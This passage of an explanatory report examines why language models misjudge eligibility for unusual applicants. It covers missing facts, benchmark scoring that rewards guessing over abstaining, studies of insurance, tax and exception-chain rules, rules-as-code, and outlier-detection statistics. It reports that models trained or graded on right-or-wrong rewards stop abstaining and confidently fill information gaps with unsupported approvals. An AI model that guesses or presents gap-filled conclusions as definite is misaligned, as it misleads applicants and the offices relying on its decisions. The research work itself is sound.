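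The singleton rate therefore cannot predict how often a model will draw the wrong conclusion from rules it has been given. A more general inequality from Kalai and colleagues does cover such mistakes. It sets a base model's minimum error rate at about twice the rate at which the model fails to tell valid responses from invalid ones in an equal mix of the two. But applying the inequality requires first measuring that failure rate for the rules in question. Errors in combining rules also have their own causes, such as exceptions that override one another.

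The theorem is much more relevant to details the model has to recall. The age limits of a national benefit probably appear in thousands of documents, but a town's income limit, the date a minor rule took effect, or the list of papers a small agency accepts as proof of residence may appear in one or none. If an applicant's case depends on such a detail and the office has not supplied it, the model's answer may be a guess even when its reasoning is flawless.

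Attaching the current rules to the request means the model mostly doesn't have to recall them. A search tool can also help if it finds the right page. Neither can supply a fact about the applicant that nobody recorded, and in that case the model should say that the file is incomplete.

### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers put the models that offices use through *post-training*, partly to make them more truthful. This stage, which base models have not gone through, can teach a model to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, rejects the view that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain.

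Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep guessing because of how the field grades them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a 10% chance of being correct, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining under this system, so developers who try to raise their scores will end up with models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

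They propose that each test question state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, because its expected score is 0.2 points. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. The same model's expected score for answering would then be −1 point, so it should abstain.

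*KARL* (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on factual questions with different rewards. When the reward distinguished only between right and wrong answers, the models completely stopped abstaining. A reward that accounted for the limits of each model's knowledge reduced hallucination by 38.6% for Llama and 20.3% for Qwen compared with prompting alone, and slightly improved accuracy. This is good evidence that rewards can produce guessing, but it does not establish how much of the guessing by commercial models comes from developers trying to raise benchmark scores.

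Models with similar knowledge can also differ greatly in how often they guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the entity 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of its responses and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained more. *HalluHard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often when it reasoned before answering, especially on obscure topics, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. An office therefore can't assume that a reasoning mode will make a model abstain more often.

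*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* found an even wider range. The researchers gave 57 models 200 invented species names and told them they could answer "NA" for an unknown species. The best model made something up for 0.5% of the names and the worst for 92%. Some models can therefore abstain, at least when there is nothing to know. A missing fact in an application may be harder to notice, because most of the file is real and looks complete.

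Abstaining also has drawbacks. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions. A benefit office whose model abstained this often would have to pass about half of its cases to staff, including many that the model could have decided correctly.

### Why unusual files are more often incomplete

The more unusual an applicant's circumstances, the more facts the rules tend to require. A salaried borrower with a long financial record may only have to document their salary, existing debts and past repayments. For Halina, the lender may also want to know the profit from her self-employment, how long she has been in business, whether she supports her adult child, and whether she has a credit record in another country. If each required fact is missing from 5% of files, independently of the others, the chance that a file is incomplete rises from 14%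 when it needs three facts to 30% when it needs seven.

The 5% figure is probably too low for Halina's four extra facts. Organisations design their forms around the typical applicant, so a form may ask for a monthly salary but have no field for business expenses. The caregiver assessment with no place to record an amputation was a more serious case of the same problem.

A model that fills gaps in a file with whatever is usual is more likely to be wrong about an unusual applicant. Suppose Halina's file does not record whether her adult child depends on her financially, and most adult children in the model's training text support themselves. A model that assumes the same about Halina's child will miss that this one is a student. For a typical applicant, such an assumption would usually be correct, and nobody would notice that the model had made it.

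### A test on incomplete insurance cases

Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, tested whether models detect that a required fact is missing. They used South Korea's national rules on which cancer drugs the public insurer pays for, and covered 74 drug treatments for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer. They wrote three cases for each treatment, one for each possible outcome, for a total of 222.

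A case is *eligible* if it meets every condition and *ineligible* if it clearly violates at least one. It is *undeterminable* if it violates none but lacks the information to check at least one. For example, the insurer pays for the drug topotecan, used on its own, for cervical cancer if the cancer has returned and topotecan is the patient's second line of treatment. The case is ineligible if topotecan is the first line, and undeterminable if the only information given is that the cancer has returned.

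The researchers gave six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the official rules as a PDF and definitions of the three outcomes, so the models did not need to recall the rules. The instructions explicitly allowed them to withhold a decision. Each model judged every case three times, and the researchers took the majority answer.

Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% to 88.7%. The models correctly identified 93.2% to 98.6% of the eligible cases and 86.5% to 97.3% of the ineligible ones, but only 44.6% to 70.3% of the undeterminable ones. These are their answers on the 74 undeterminable cases:

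| Model | Undeterminable (correct) | Eligible | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 28.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.8% | 41.9% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 44.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 55.4% | 41.9% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7% | 47.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.6% | 50.0% | 5.4% |

Nearly all the errors on these cases were approvals. This is partly because an undeterminable case, by definition, violates no stated condition, so a model that overlooks the missing fact finds only reasons to approve. A mistaken approval can leave the hospital unpaid, because the Korean insurer reviews claims after treatment and can refuse them. One cycle of treatment typically costs 3 to 6 million won, or about 2,200 to 4,400 US dollars.

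The six models gave 235 wrong answers in total. Seo and colleagues classify 196 of them (83.4%) as *information gap-filling*, in which the model reached a definite result although a required fact was missing. In 20 others, the model misapplied a condition, and in the remaining 19 it called a case undeterminable when there was enough information to decide it.

The 83.4% depends on the mix of cases, because gap-filling can only happen in undeterminable cases and the researchers made these a third of the test. The error rates for each kind of case are more useful to an office with a different mix. The models were wrong in 44% of their judgments on undeterminable cases and 4.4% of those on the other cases.

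### Guessing or overlooking

Gap-filling looks like the behaviour that Kalai and colleagues describe, but the Korean study did not investigate its cause. In many cases the model may not have detected the gap. The largest group of these errors came from ignoring the subheadings that state the purpose of the treatment. The same drugs can appear under several purposes with different conditions, and the insurer pays only for the purpose under which the treatment is listed. Most models also consistently missed the requirement that certain drugs come from an approved institution, which appears only in the footnotes. Better incentives to express uncertainty would not help when a model has overlooked a condition and so has no uncertainty about it.

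None of the three remedies tested significantly improved accuracy. Converting the PDF to structured text reduced accuracy for all six models, by more than ten percentage points for the two Claude models, probably because the conversion lost part of the layout that showed the logic of the rules. Giving the models a web search tool made no significant difference, as they used it in at most 3.2% of cases. An instruction that described the layout of the rules and told the models to check every condition step by step did not significantly improve any model either.

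The models recognised 78.9% of undeterminable cases for cervical cancer, 63.5% for ovarian cancer and only 16.7% for uterine cancer. Seo and colleagues link the poor result for uterine cancer to the complexity of its rules, but uterine and ovarian treatments both average 4.5 conditions. Uterine cancer does have the longest lists, with up to 11 conditions, but too few of its treatments have long lists to account for the result. Every uterine treatment has at least three conditions, so with an average of 4.5, at most five of the 17 can have eight or more. Even if every model had failed on all five, most of the failures would still have been on treatments with shorter lists. Where a condition appears in the document may matter more than the number of conditions, though the study did not test the two separately.

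The figures may be a poor guide to ordinary insurance work. The researchers invented all the cases and wrote the ineligible and undeterminable ones so that only one or two conditions were violated or impossible to check. Real files might contain more obvious gaps, which would make the task easier, but they are also less tidy than the structured lists in this test. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also did not measure how well human experts do on the same cases. While they were preparing the test, a nurse who reviews insurance claims found 11 cases that did not fully reflect a qualifying condition, even though three cancer specialists had already checked them.

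Some of the models' answers that the test counts as errors would be sensible in a clinic. If a patient's file mentions no earlier treatment, a doctor may reasonably infer that there was none. The test treats the omission as missing evidence, because an insurer needs a record before it pays. A model that has learned doctors' reasoning from medical text could therefore approve a claim that the insurer's rules leave open. To prevent this, an office would have to specify for each condition whether no mention in the file counts as a "no" or as a missing answer.

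## Why overlapping rules and exceptions multiply errors

A language model can have every rule and fact it needs and still combine them wrongly. Each extra condition is another chance to make a mistake. Unusual applicants like Halina often don't meet the standard rule, so their results depend on its exceptions, and on the exceptions to those.

### How errors add up

If a model judges each condition correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every condition right in 91% of cases with three conditions (0.97³) but only 72% of cases with eleven (0.97¹¹). The longest lists in the Korean insurance rules that Seo and colleagues used have eleven conditions.

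Conditions can also affect each other, for example when one exception cancels another. A policy with n conditions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of conditions, so three conditions form 3 pairs and eleven form 55. Most pairs in a real policy probably don't interact, but someone still has to work out which ones do.

Errors are often not independent. If several conditions rely on the same passage and the model misreads it, one case will contain several errors, while others may contain none. If all the errors fell on the same 3% of cases, the other 97% would be entirely right. If no two errors fell on the same case, 33% of cases with eleven conditions would contain an error, leaving 67% right. The 72% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst possible, and clustered errors would make the true figure higher.

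This holds only if the model is right 97% of the time on each condition. It may do worse on a condition that refers to three others than on one that stands alone. If it were right 90% of the time on each condition, with independent errors, it would get only 31% of cases with eleven conditions entirely right.

A wrong judgment doesn't always change the decision. If an applicant fails two conditions and the model misses one of these failures, the refusal is still correct.

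In Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab*, nine models filled in US federal returns for 55 invented taxpayers. The most accurate on key fields, Claude Fable 5.1, got 91.9% of them right, but no model got every key field right on more than 64.0% of the returns. If errors were independent, 91.9% accuracy per field would yield about 66% perfect returns with five key fields and 43% with ten. A return probably has more than five key fields, so the errors seem to cluster. The strongest models made most of their remaining errors on a few tax issues. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average.

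Fable 5.1 also reached the correct final result on 81.8% of the returns, so on at least 17.8% of the returns it did so despite an error in a key field. Models have improved a lot at this kind of work. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) found that the best models of the time correctly calculated fewer than a third of a simplified set of returns.

### An exception chain, step by step

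An *exception chain* is a rule of the form "A is required unless B, unless C overrides B". Here is a fictional lender's chain, applied to Halina:

| | Rule | Halina |
|---|---|---|
| A | Applicants need three years of financial records in the country. | She has two. |
| B | Applicants with a salaried job do not need the three years. | She has a salaried job. |
| C | Applicants with income from self-employment cannot use exception B. | She has such income. |
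| D | Anyone who has repaid an earlier loan from this lender does not need the three years, whatever their income. | She has repaid one. |

An applicant passes if A is true, if B is true and C is not, or if D is true. Halina doesn't meet A. She meets B, but C is also true, so that exception doesn't apply. She still passes because she meets D, which doesn't depend on B or C.

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes two ways in which language models get such chains wrong. In *exemption anchoring*, the model finds that the applicant fails the main requirement and then gives too little weight to the exceptions. It would refuse Halina for having two years of records instead of three, without properly considering D. In *exception chain collapse*, the model considers the exceptions but combines them incorrectly. It might take C to cancel every exception, including D, and the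 lender would see the same wrong refusal as in the first case.

A model can also reach the correct result for the wrong reason. If it overlooks C, it will approve Halina under B. With the same mistake, it would wrongly approve someone with the same records and income who has never repaid a loan to this lender.

Four yes-or-no facts can combine in 16 ways. A model that ignores all the exceptions gets 5 of the 16 combinations wrong. One that lets C cancel D gets 2 wrong, and one that ignores only C gets 1 wrong. All these errors affect people with less than three years of records. If 95% of applicants have three years or more, a model that never applies any exception will be right for at least 95% of applicants, so a test on a random sample of past applications could easily miss the errors.

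### A test of exception chains

Simpson, Kozak and Doake are affiliated with Aethis, which develops the rule engine they compare with language models, so they have a commercial interest in the language models doing badly. However, they published their test cases and results, including several that weaken their argument.

The test has 225 cases in four sets. Two sets, with 56 and 43 cases, cover requirements for British citizenship. The third has 68 cases and uses an invented law about spacecraft crews. The fourth has 58 and uses invented construction insurance wording, modelled on clauses from the London market. The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though not every model on every set. They gave each model the full text of the rules and the applicant's facts as structured fields, asked for a decision three times, and took the majority answer.

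The spacecraft law has a chain much like the lender's. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt from this, except on orbital missions. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is always exempt. The researchers ran the spacecraft cases in March 2026 and repeated some of the tests in April:

| Model | Correct in March 2026 | Correct in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
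| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | not repeated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 of 68 | not repeated |

In March, all seven of Opus 4.6's errors were refusals of people who qualified. The researchers ran each case ten times, and the model never answered correctly in the 70 trials, so asking it again would not have exposed the mistake. One of the hardest cases was a 59-year-old with 1,000 flight hours and no licence, whom Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Simpson and colleagues think that most of the models wrongly treated the 1,000-hour exemption as dependent on age.

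Another prompt told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about exception chains. This reduced Opus 4.6's false refusals from seven to four but added 20 false approvals, so its score fell from 61 to 44. It now approved people with 499 flight hours or an expired medical certificate. The advice was accurate, but the model applied exemptions too freely once it was told to look for them. This was only one prompt, and a better one may exist. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 made one error.

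By April, six of Opus 4.6's seven errors had disappeared, with the same prompt and under the same model name. GPT-5.4 made two errors on the 58 insurance cases in March and none in April, even with 16 more cases added. Neither company had announced a new version. If an office tests a model before using it, the results may therefore no longer apply a month later. Performance can also get worse, as Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower in April.

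The researchers also wrote 20 harder insurance cases. Opus 4.7 got 18 right, and Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got 19 each. All three wrongly approved the same claim, so errors on exception chains aren't always refusals. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right when set to reason before answering. An earlier version of the paper reported that GPT-5.4 did worse on exception chains with this setting, but the researchers withdrew that finding after failing to reproduce it.

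The rule engine's score of 225 out of 225 was almost guaranteed, because the researchers defined the correct answers by the same coded rules that the engine ran. They also designed 20 of the 68 spacecraft cases after seeing where language models failed. The results therefore show that language models can fail in this way, but they can't be used to estimate how often the failure affects ordinary applicants.

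### Whether depth is the cause

Simpson and colleagues attribute the failures to the number of levels in the chain of rules. The three strongest models in the March test made no errors on the British citizenship cases, which have only one or two levels. The researchers connect this to *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Dziri and colleagues found that language models of that time did worse as a task required more steps, even when they could do each step on its own.

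The depth of exceptions doesn't fully explain the results. The models may have struggled with the spacecraft law partly because it was unfamiliar, since the researchers invented it, whereas British nationality law is public and widely discussed. But in April, Sonnet 4.6 did better on the insurance wording, which is also invented, even though it has five levels of exceptions and the spacecraft law has three. It got 97% of the insurance cases right and 88% of the spacecraft cases.

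Models also get mixed results on a test of real benefit rules. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) has 459 questions about SNAP, the US food benefit, and scores models on a random subset of 230. A second model plays the person who needs help and answers follow-up questions, and a third grades the advice against criteria checked by policy experts. In the current version, updated on 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 is first with 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9%.

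Claude Fable 5 had the best score in the June Vals AI version, at 71.7%. It scores 70.4% in the current version, so the best score has risen by about 6.5 points on the same test.

These percentages are the share of criteria met, not the share of questions answered correctly. A question has about six or seven criteria. If a model met each criterion independently 76.9% of the time, it would meet all of them on only 16% of questions with seven criteria. The real share is probably higher, for the same reason as with tax returns. A gap of two points between models means little, because the grading model agreed with human experts on only 80.6% of the criteria in a check.

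Vals AI reports that "complexity compounds errors", meaning that accuracy drops when a question combines several rules, such as those on household members, income deductions and state limits. This is the experts' interpretation of the results by topic. Vals AI gives no scores by number of rules, so the size of the effect is unknown.

In some of its other results, more layers of rules did not clearly mean more errors. Nine of the states in the comparison run SNAP through counties, regions or districts, which adds a layer of local procedures. Their median score was 57.9%, against 59.9% for the 33 states that run it centrally, and the middle halves of the two groups largely overlap. Questions about exceptions to the work requirements also scored in the upper half of topics. Vals AI suggests this is because the models had seen a lot of recent discussion of those rules. The models did worse on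 changes for immigrants made at the same time. Their familiarity with a rule may therefore affect how often they err as much as the rule's complexity does.

Smaller tests give mixed evidence. In *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI*, Ponak reports on a pilot with 30 SNAP questions, in which small, older models generally did well on simple questions and struggled with layered ones, such as those about families whose members have different immigration statuses. The pilot doesn't give separate scores for the two kinds of question. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino reports how about 45 models answered one intricate question about SNAP's asset limits. Newer models did much better, but one question can't show that the improvement extends to other rules.

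### Single rules and whole policies

Language models apply a single clear rule very reliably. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested eight models on short decisions about loans, emergency care and appeals against grades. They changed the fact that decided a case and checked whether the decision changed too. One loan case required a credit score of at least 680, so raising the score from 672 to 700 should turn a refusal into an approval. The models responded correctly 97% to 100% of the time in four financial and medical scenarios. Some of the eight were small models already old by 2026, so current ones should do at least as well.

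The rates were only 44% and 55% in two scenarios about grade appeals, where the models had to judge whether a student's documents were good enough. These scenarios have few rules and no chain of exceptions, so even a short rule can be hard to apply if it calls for judgment. Chun and Elkins also left rules with many waivers out of an extra set of immigration cases, because a hardship story could legitimately affect decisions under those rules. The high scores therefore apply only to rules with clear thresholds, not to exceptions.

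In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the Austrian bank Erste Bank's policy on lending to companies, which has 50 pages and 90 numbered paragraphs. The model first extracted the rules that an application could be checked against. Five runs produced nearly the same rules, and Voboril kept 36 of them. The model then compared each rule separately with 11 real loan applications, for a total of 396 checks.

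Erste Bank's staff already knew of 13 "policy exceptions" in these applications. The bank uses this term for departures from policy that staff must document, not for exceptions written into a rule. The model flagged 11 of the 13. It detected another but marked it as compliant because the application already mentioned it. It missed the last because it could not determine whether some conditions listed at the end of the application belonged to the new loan or an earlier one. It also found problems that reviewers had overlooked, such as missing collateral.

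Checking one rule at a time means the model doesn't have to apply all 36 at once, but errors still add up. If each check were independently right 97% of the time, only about a third of applications would get through all 36 without an error. The model marked 106 of the 396 checks as something other than compliant, or nearly ten per application, although some of these concerned the same problem. Voboril did not count the false alarms, because that would have taken too much expert work, but says the model tended to flag too much. The study covered only 11 applications, so it shows little more than that the method is useful to a reviewer.

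### Writing the rules as code

One remedy is to have a language model turn the policy into code once and have a rule engine apply that code to every applicant. This is a form of *rules as code*, the practice of writing laws and policies in a form that a computer can execute. The practice is much older than language models. Simpson and colleagues cite a 1986 paper in which Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program by hand.

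The language model reads the policy and writes each rule as code, ideally with a reference to the passage it came from. Experts invent test applicants whose correct results they know, and developers fix the code until it gives those results. For each real applicant, a person or a language model then fills in the facts the code needs, and the rule engine computes the result.

The engine can't produce exemption anchoring or exception chain collapse by itself. For Halina, it computes "A, or B and not C, or D". Since D is true, the result is true regardless of the rest. The engine will give the same result next month, even if the language model's provider has changed the model. If the result is wrong, a reviewer can trace it to a particular rule or fact.

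There is some evidence that writing the rules as code improves accuracy. In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) used the rules of 82 benefits and services in New York City. A model had to question a simulated person and then decide what their household could get. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of the model's approvals that were correct with the share of eligible cases it found, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o scored 40.8 when it answered directly, 35.7 when it reasoned in text before each step, and 55.6 when it first wrote the rules as code and used the code to choose its questions. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may be much smaller today.

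Simpson and colleagues also compared the two approaches on nine tasks from LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tests. In one approach, a language model extracted the facts and the rule engine applied the rules. In the other, each of three language models worked alone. On a task about hearsay evidence, where the rule has several parts, the combined system got 45 of 47 cases right, and the models alone got 35 to 40. On a task about which court has jurisdiction over a person, the combined system got 24 of 25 right, no better than two of the models alone.

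The researchers had picked those tasks because they suited the engine, and had seen the test cases while preparing the engine. On six other tasks, which they chose at random, the engine had no statistically significant lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7. It had a large lead over GPT-5.4, but most of that probably came from the format of the prompt. With a simpler prompt on one of these tasks, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 54% to 93%, against the engine's 97%. The approach therefore seems to help most when a rule has several parts that must be combined, as the theory predicts.

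### When the code is wrong

If the lender's code lets C cancel D, it wrongly refuses every self-employed applicant with a short record and a repaid loan. A language model that rereads the policy for each applicant might decide some of these cases correctly.

The Digital Government Hub experiments on writing such code ran from June 2024 to February 2025 and covered SNAP and Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. In one of the four experiments, researchers gave GPT-4o official documents from seven states and asked it questions about the two programmes, according to Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI*. In others, they had models summarise policy in machine-readable form, or generate code using retrieved documents or extra training. The models still needed outside knowledge and human oversight when the policy had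 complex logic. Current models are far better programmers, so these results are no longer good evidence of how often models fail.

However, better programming doesn't resolve unclear policy. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can lead a language model to write incomplete or incorrect rules. People have the same difficulty. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes how legally trained people who coded the Australian Copyright Act produced different versions unless they had first agreed on what the key terms meant.

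Some coding errors affect only unusual applicants. *IRONPROOF* (2026) examines the translation of old business software from COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, into Python. It reports confirmed errors in 38 programs translated by a language model. In ten of these, the model had mistranslated nested branches or conditions combined with AND, OR or NOT, and the resulting program failed only for certain ranges of inputs. A similar error in a benefit rule would leave most applicants unaffected, so a test with typical applicants would miss it.

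A program can produce the correct answer even when its code is wrong. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) examined nine public tests of how well AI systems apply written rules. In one tax case, Alice should get a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her father, who is her dependent. The program that came with the test counted her father twice and left Alice out. The total was still $4,000, so the program passed. The same code would give no exemption to a taxpayer without dependents.

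Xiao and Cai also found errors in answer keys, so some published error rates for language models are too high. RuleArena, one of the nine tests, includes 300 tax problems. On one line of the tax form, taxpayers must enter zero if a subtraction gives zero or less. The program that generated the answer key missed this exception, which is the kind of mistake the test was meant to detect in language models. In one problem, the key listed a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703, so a model that followed the form would be marked wrong. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of the 300 answers.

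Developers can find many such errors by testing combinations of conditions instead of typical applicants. The lender's four conditions have only 16 combinations, and eleven yes-or-no conditions have 2,048. A computer can run through these in moments, but somebody has to know the correct result for each. Alternatively, two teams can code the same policy separately and look for applicants on whom the two versions disagree. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* mentions that a second coding of the French family benefit rules revealed a rule missing from an existing program, OpenFisca. This method misses errors that both teams make, such as misreading an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

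### When the facts are wrong or the rules are silent

A rule engine removes errors in combining conditions, but its results still depend on the facts it receives. If a language model extracts eleven facts from a file and gets each right 97% of the time, independently, all eleven are right in only 72% of cases, as before. In the other 28%, the engine applies the rules correctly to at least one wrong fact. Simpson and colleagues avoided this problem in their main test by supplying the facts as structured fields.

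In their LegalBench comparison, where a language model did extract the facts, the combined system made 49 errors in 949 cases. Nearly all were on tasks where the "fact" was itself a judgment about what a clause or other text meant. A rule engine can also fill in missing facts, as the language models in the Korean test did, if its software treats an empty field as "no".

Asking the applicant follow-up questions can help. In the current version of Public Benefits Bench, models without web search met 52.7% of the criteria on average when they could ask such questions and 28.2% when they had to answer at once. The size of this benefit is uncertain, since the gap was much smaller in the June version, where the scores were 50.0% and 42.9%.

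Testing cannot cover situations that the policy's writers never thought of. Suppose Halina repaid her earlier loan to a small bank that the lender has since taken over. The policy doesn't specify whether this counts as a loan "from this lender". The form offers only yes and no, so the clerk or language model filling it in has to choose one, perhaps without detecting the ambiguity. The engine then returns a result that looks as certain as any other. Developers can add a third value, "unclear", that stops the engine and sends the case to a person, but this helps only if the clerk or model detects that the policy has no answer.

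## Detecting an unusual profile from its data

An office can measure how unusual an applicant's recorded data is before the system decides, even though it cannot foresee every situation that its policy fails to cover. Software compares the profile with past cases and produces an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. If the score is high, the office can pass the case to a person. The methods in this section work on structured data such as age, income and years of credit history. Language models, which read free text, need other detectors.

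### Range and consistency checks

A range check compares each value with fixed limits, such as the lowest and highest values in the training data, and returns a pass or a fail. If past customers were between 18 and 91 years old, a mistyped age of 580 fails, but so does a real applicant aged 97. A consistency check compares several fields using a hand-written rule, for example that nobody can have worked for longer than they have been alive.

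These checks take little computation, and a failure identifies the field that caused it. Halina passes them all, because many customers are 58 and many have two-year records. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, build range limits into a classifier and note that these limits can't detect a new kind of case if all its values lie within the observed ranges. The lender could add a rule for people over 50 with short records, but 38 attributes form 703 pairs and 8,436 combinations of three.

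### Mahalanobis distance

*Mahalanobis distance* takes combinations of attributes into account. It gives a single number for how far an applicant's profile is from the average of past cases, adjusting for how widely each attribute varies and how strongly the attributes vary together. A higher number means a more unusual profile.

Suppose the lender's past customers have an average age of 43, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and an average credit history of 14 years, with a standard deviation of 8. Halina is 58 and has a two-year history, so she is 1.5 standard deviations above average in age and 1.5 below average in credit history. Her standardised profile is (+1.5, −1.5). Another customer is also 58 but has a 26-year history, so her profile is (+1.5, +1.5). All of these values are ordinary, since about 13% of people are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the average on any normally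 distributed attribute.

Older people usually have longer credit histories. If the correlation between the two attributes is 0.9, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a profile (a, b) is

D² = (a² − 2 × 0.9 × ab + b²) / (1 − 0.9²)

For the other customer, the squared distance is (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19, or about 2.4. For Halina, the middle term changes sign, which gives (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45. If the two attributes together follow a normal distribution, only 1% of customers have a squared distance above 9.2. With that cut-off, the lender would flag Halina but not the other customer.

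Halina's distance is so large because the gap between a customer's two standardised values is usually small. With a correlation of 0.9, the gap has a standard deviation of only 0.45. Halina's gap is 3, which is 6.7 standard deviations, and 6.7 squared is 45.

The method assumes that past customers form a single cluster around the average. If a lender serves many students and many pensioners but nobody in between, a 45-year-old may be close to the average and get a low score despite being unlike any past customer.

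Irrelevant attributes can also hide an unusual combination. Suppose a different applicant has a squared distance of 15 on age and credit history, well above the cut-off of 9.2. The lender then adds 36 attributes, unrelated to these two, on which the applicant is typical. These raise the squared distance by about 36, to about 51. But the 99% cut-off for 38 attributes is about 61, so the applicant is no longer flagged.

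### Nearest neighbours and isolation forests

*Nearest-neighbour distance* makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It compares the applicant's profile with every stored case and uses the distance to, for example, the tenth most similar one as the score. Some versions use the average distance to the ten most similar cases. The 45-year-old among students and pensioners now gets a high score, because the tenth most similar customer is far away. So does Halina, if few older customers have short records.

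The result depends on how the lender measures similarity. If the data records income in cents and age in years, differences in income will swamp differences in age. Standardising the attributes prevents this, but then a trivial attribute counts as much as an important one. If 20 training records contain the same data-entry mistake, the next record with that mistake will look normal because it has plenty of close neighbours. Conversely, very wealthy customers may all get high scores because they differ so much from each other. A variant called the *local outlier factor* corrects for this by comparing an applicant's distance to their neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours.

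An *isolation forest* measures how easily random splits of the data separate an applicant from other people. To build each tree, the software takes a random sample of past cases, splits it at a random value of a random attribute, and keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way. An applicant who is isolated after only a few splits is probably unusual. The standard version calculates the average number of splits over many trees, h, and converts it into the score 2^(−h/c), where c is the average expected for the sample size used. For samples of 256 cases, c is about 10.2, so an applicant isolated after 5 splits on average gets a score of 0.71, and one who needs 10.2 gets 0.5.

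This is fast even with many records. However, each split uses only one attribute, so an extreme value such as an age of 97 is much easier to isolate than a rare combination of ordinary values. A tree can isolate Halina only if it happens to split on both her age and her credit history.

### The model's own confidence

A lender can also look for signs of an unusual applicant in the output of its scoring model. A classifier's last step, often a function called softmax, turns its raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The *maximum softmax probability* is the largest of these. If the model gives Halina a 12% probability of default and an 88% probability of repayment, the maximum is 0.88. The lender treats a lower maximum as a sign of a more unusual case.

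Using the model's own confidence to detect unusual applicants needs no extra data or training, but it can fail in both directions. An applicant with a very common profile and a 50% risk of default looks as unusual as possible. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network assigns nearly 100% probability to one outcome far from its training data, so a very strange applicant can look completely normal.

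To measure *ensemble disagreement*, the lender trains several models on different random samples or from different random starting points, scores the applicant with each one, and calculates the spread of the scores. Suppose five models give a typical applicant default probabilities of 4%, 5%, 4%, 6% and 5%, and give Halina 2%, 9%, 15%, 5% and 24%. The standard deviation is less than one percentage point for the typical applicant and about eight points for Halina. However, models with the same design and similar data may make the same mistake. Five tree ensembles, for example, would probably all treat an income of 300,000 like one of 95,000 and give almost identical scores.

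Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) reported discouraging results for both approaches in an early study, *Trust Issues*. They trained models on two US collections of intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They left certain groups out of the training data, such as patients with epilepsy, and checked whether the models' uncertainty identified these patients as unusual. Nearly all the methods, including ensembles, failed for every group except newborns, who differed from the other patients on the largest share of attributes.

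The researchers also multiplied one attribute at a time by up to 10,000. Most of the models became more confident, so their uncertainty was much worse than random guessing at identifying the corrupted values. Two methods that modelled the patients' data without using the predictions detected these values, though they also did poorly on most of the patient groups. A simple range check would catch many such values, so an office that uses a sophisticated detector should still keep its range checks.

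### From a score to a false-alarm rate

An OOD score of 45 or 0.71 is hard to interpret by itself. A *conformal p-value* expresses it as a rank among ordinary cases. The lender sets aside n past cases that it did not use to build the score, called calibration cases, and computes their scores. The applicant's p-value is then

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the applicant's) / (n + 1)

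Suppose the lender has 999 calibration cases, and four of them score at least as high as Halina. Her p-value is (1 + 4) / 1,000, or 0.005. If the lender flags everyone with a p-value of 0.01 or less, it flags her. The best threshold depends on what reviews and mistakes cost. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyses this method in detail, using scores where low values are unusual.

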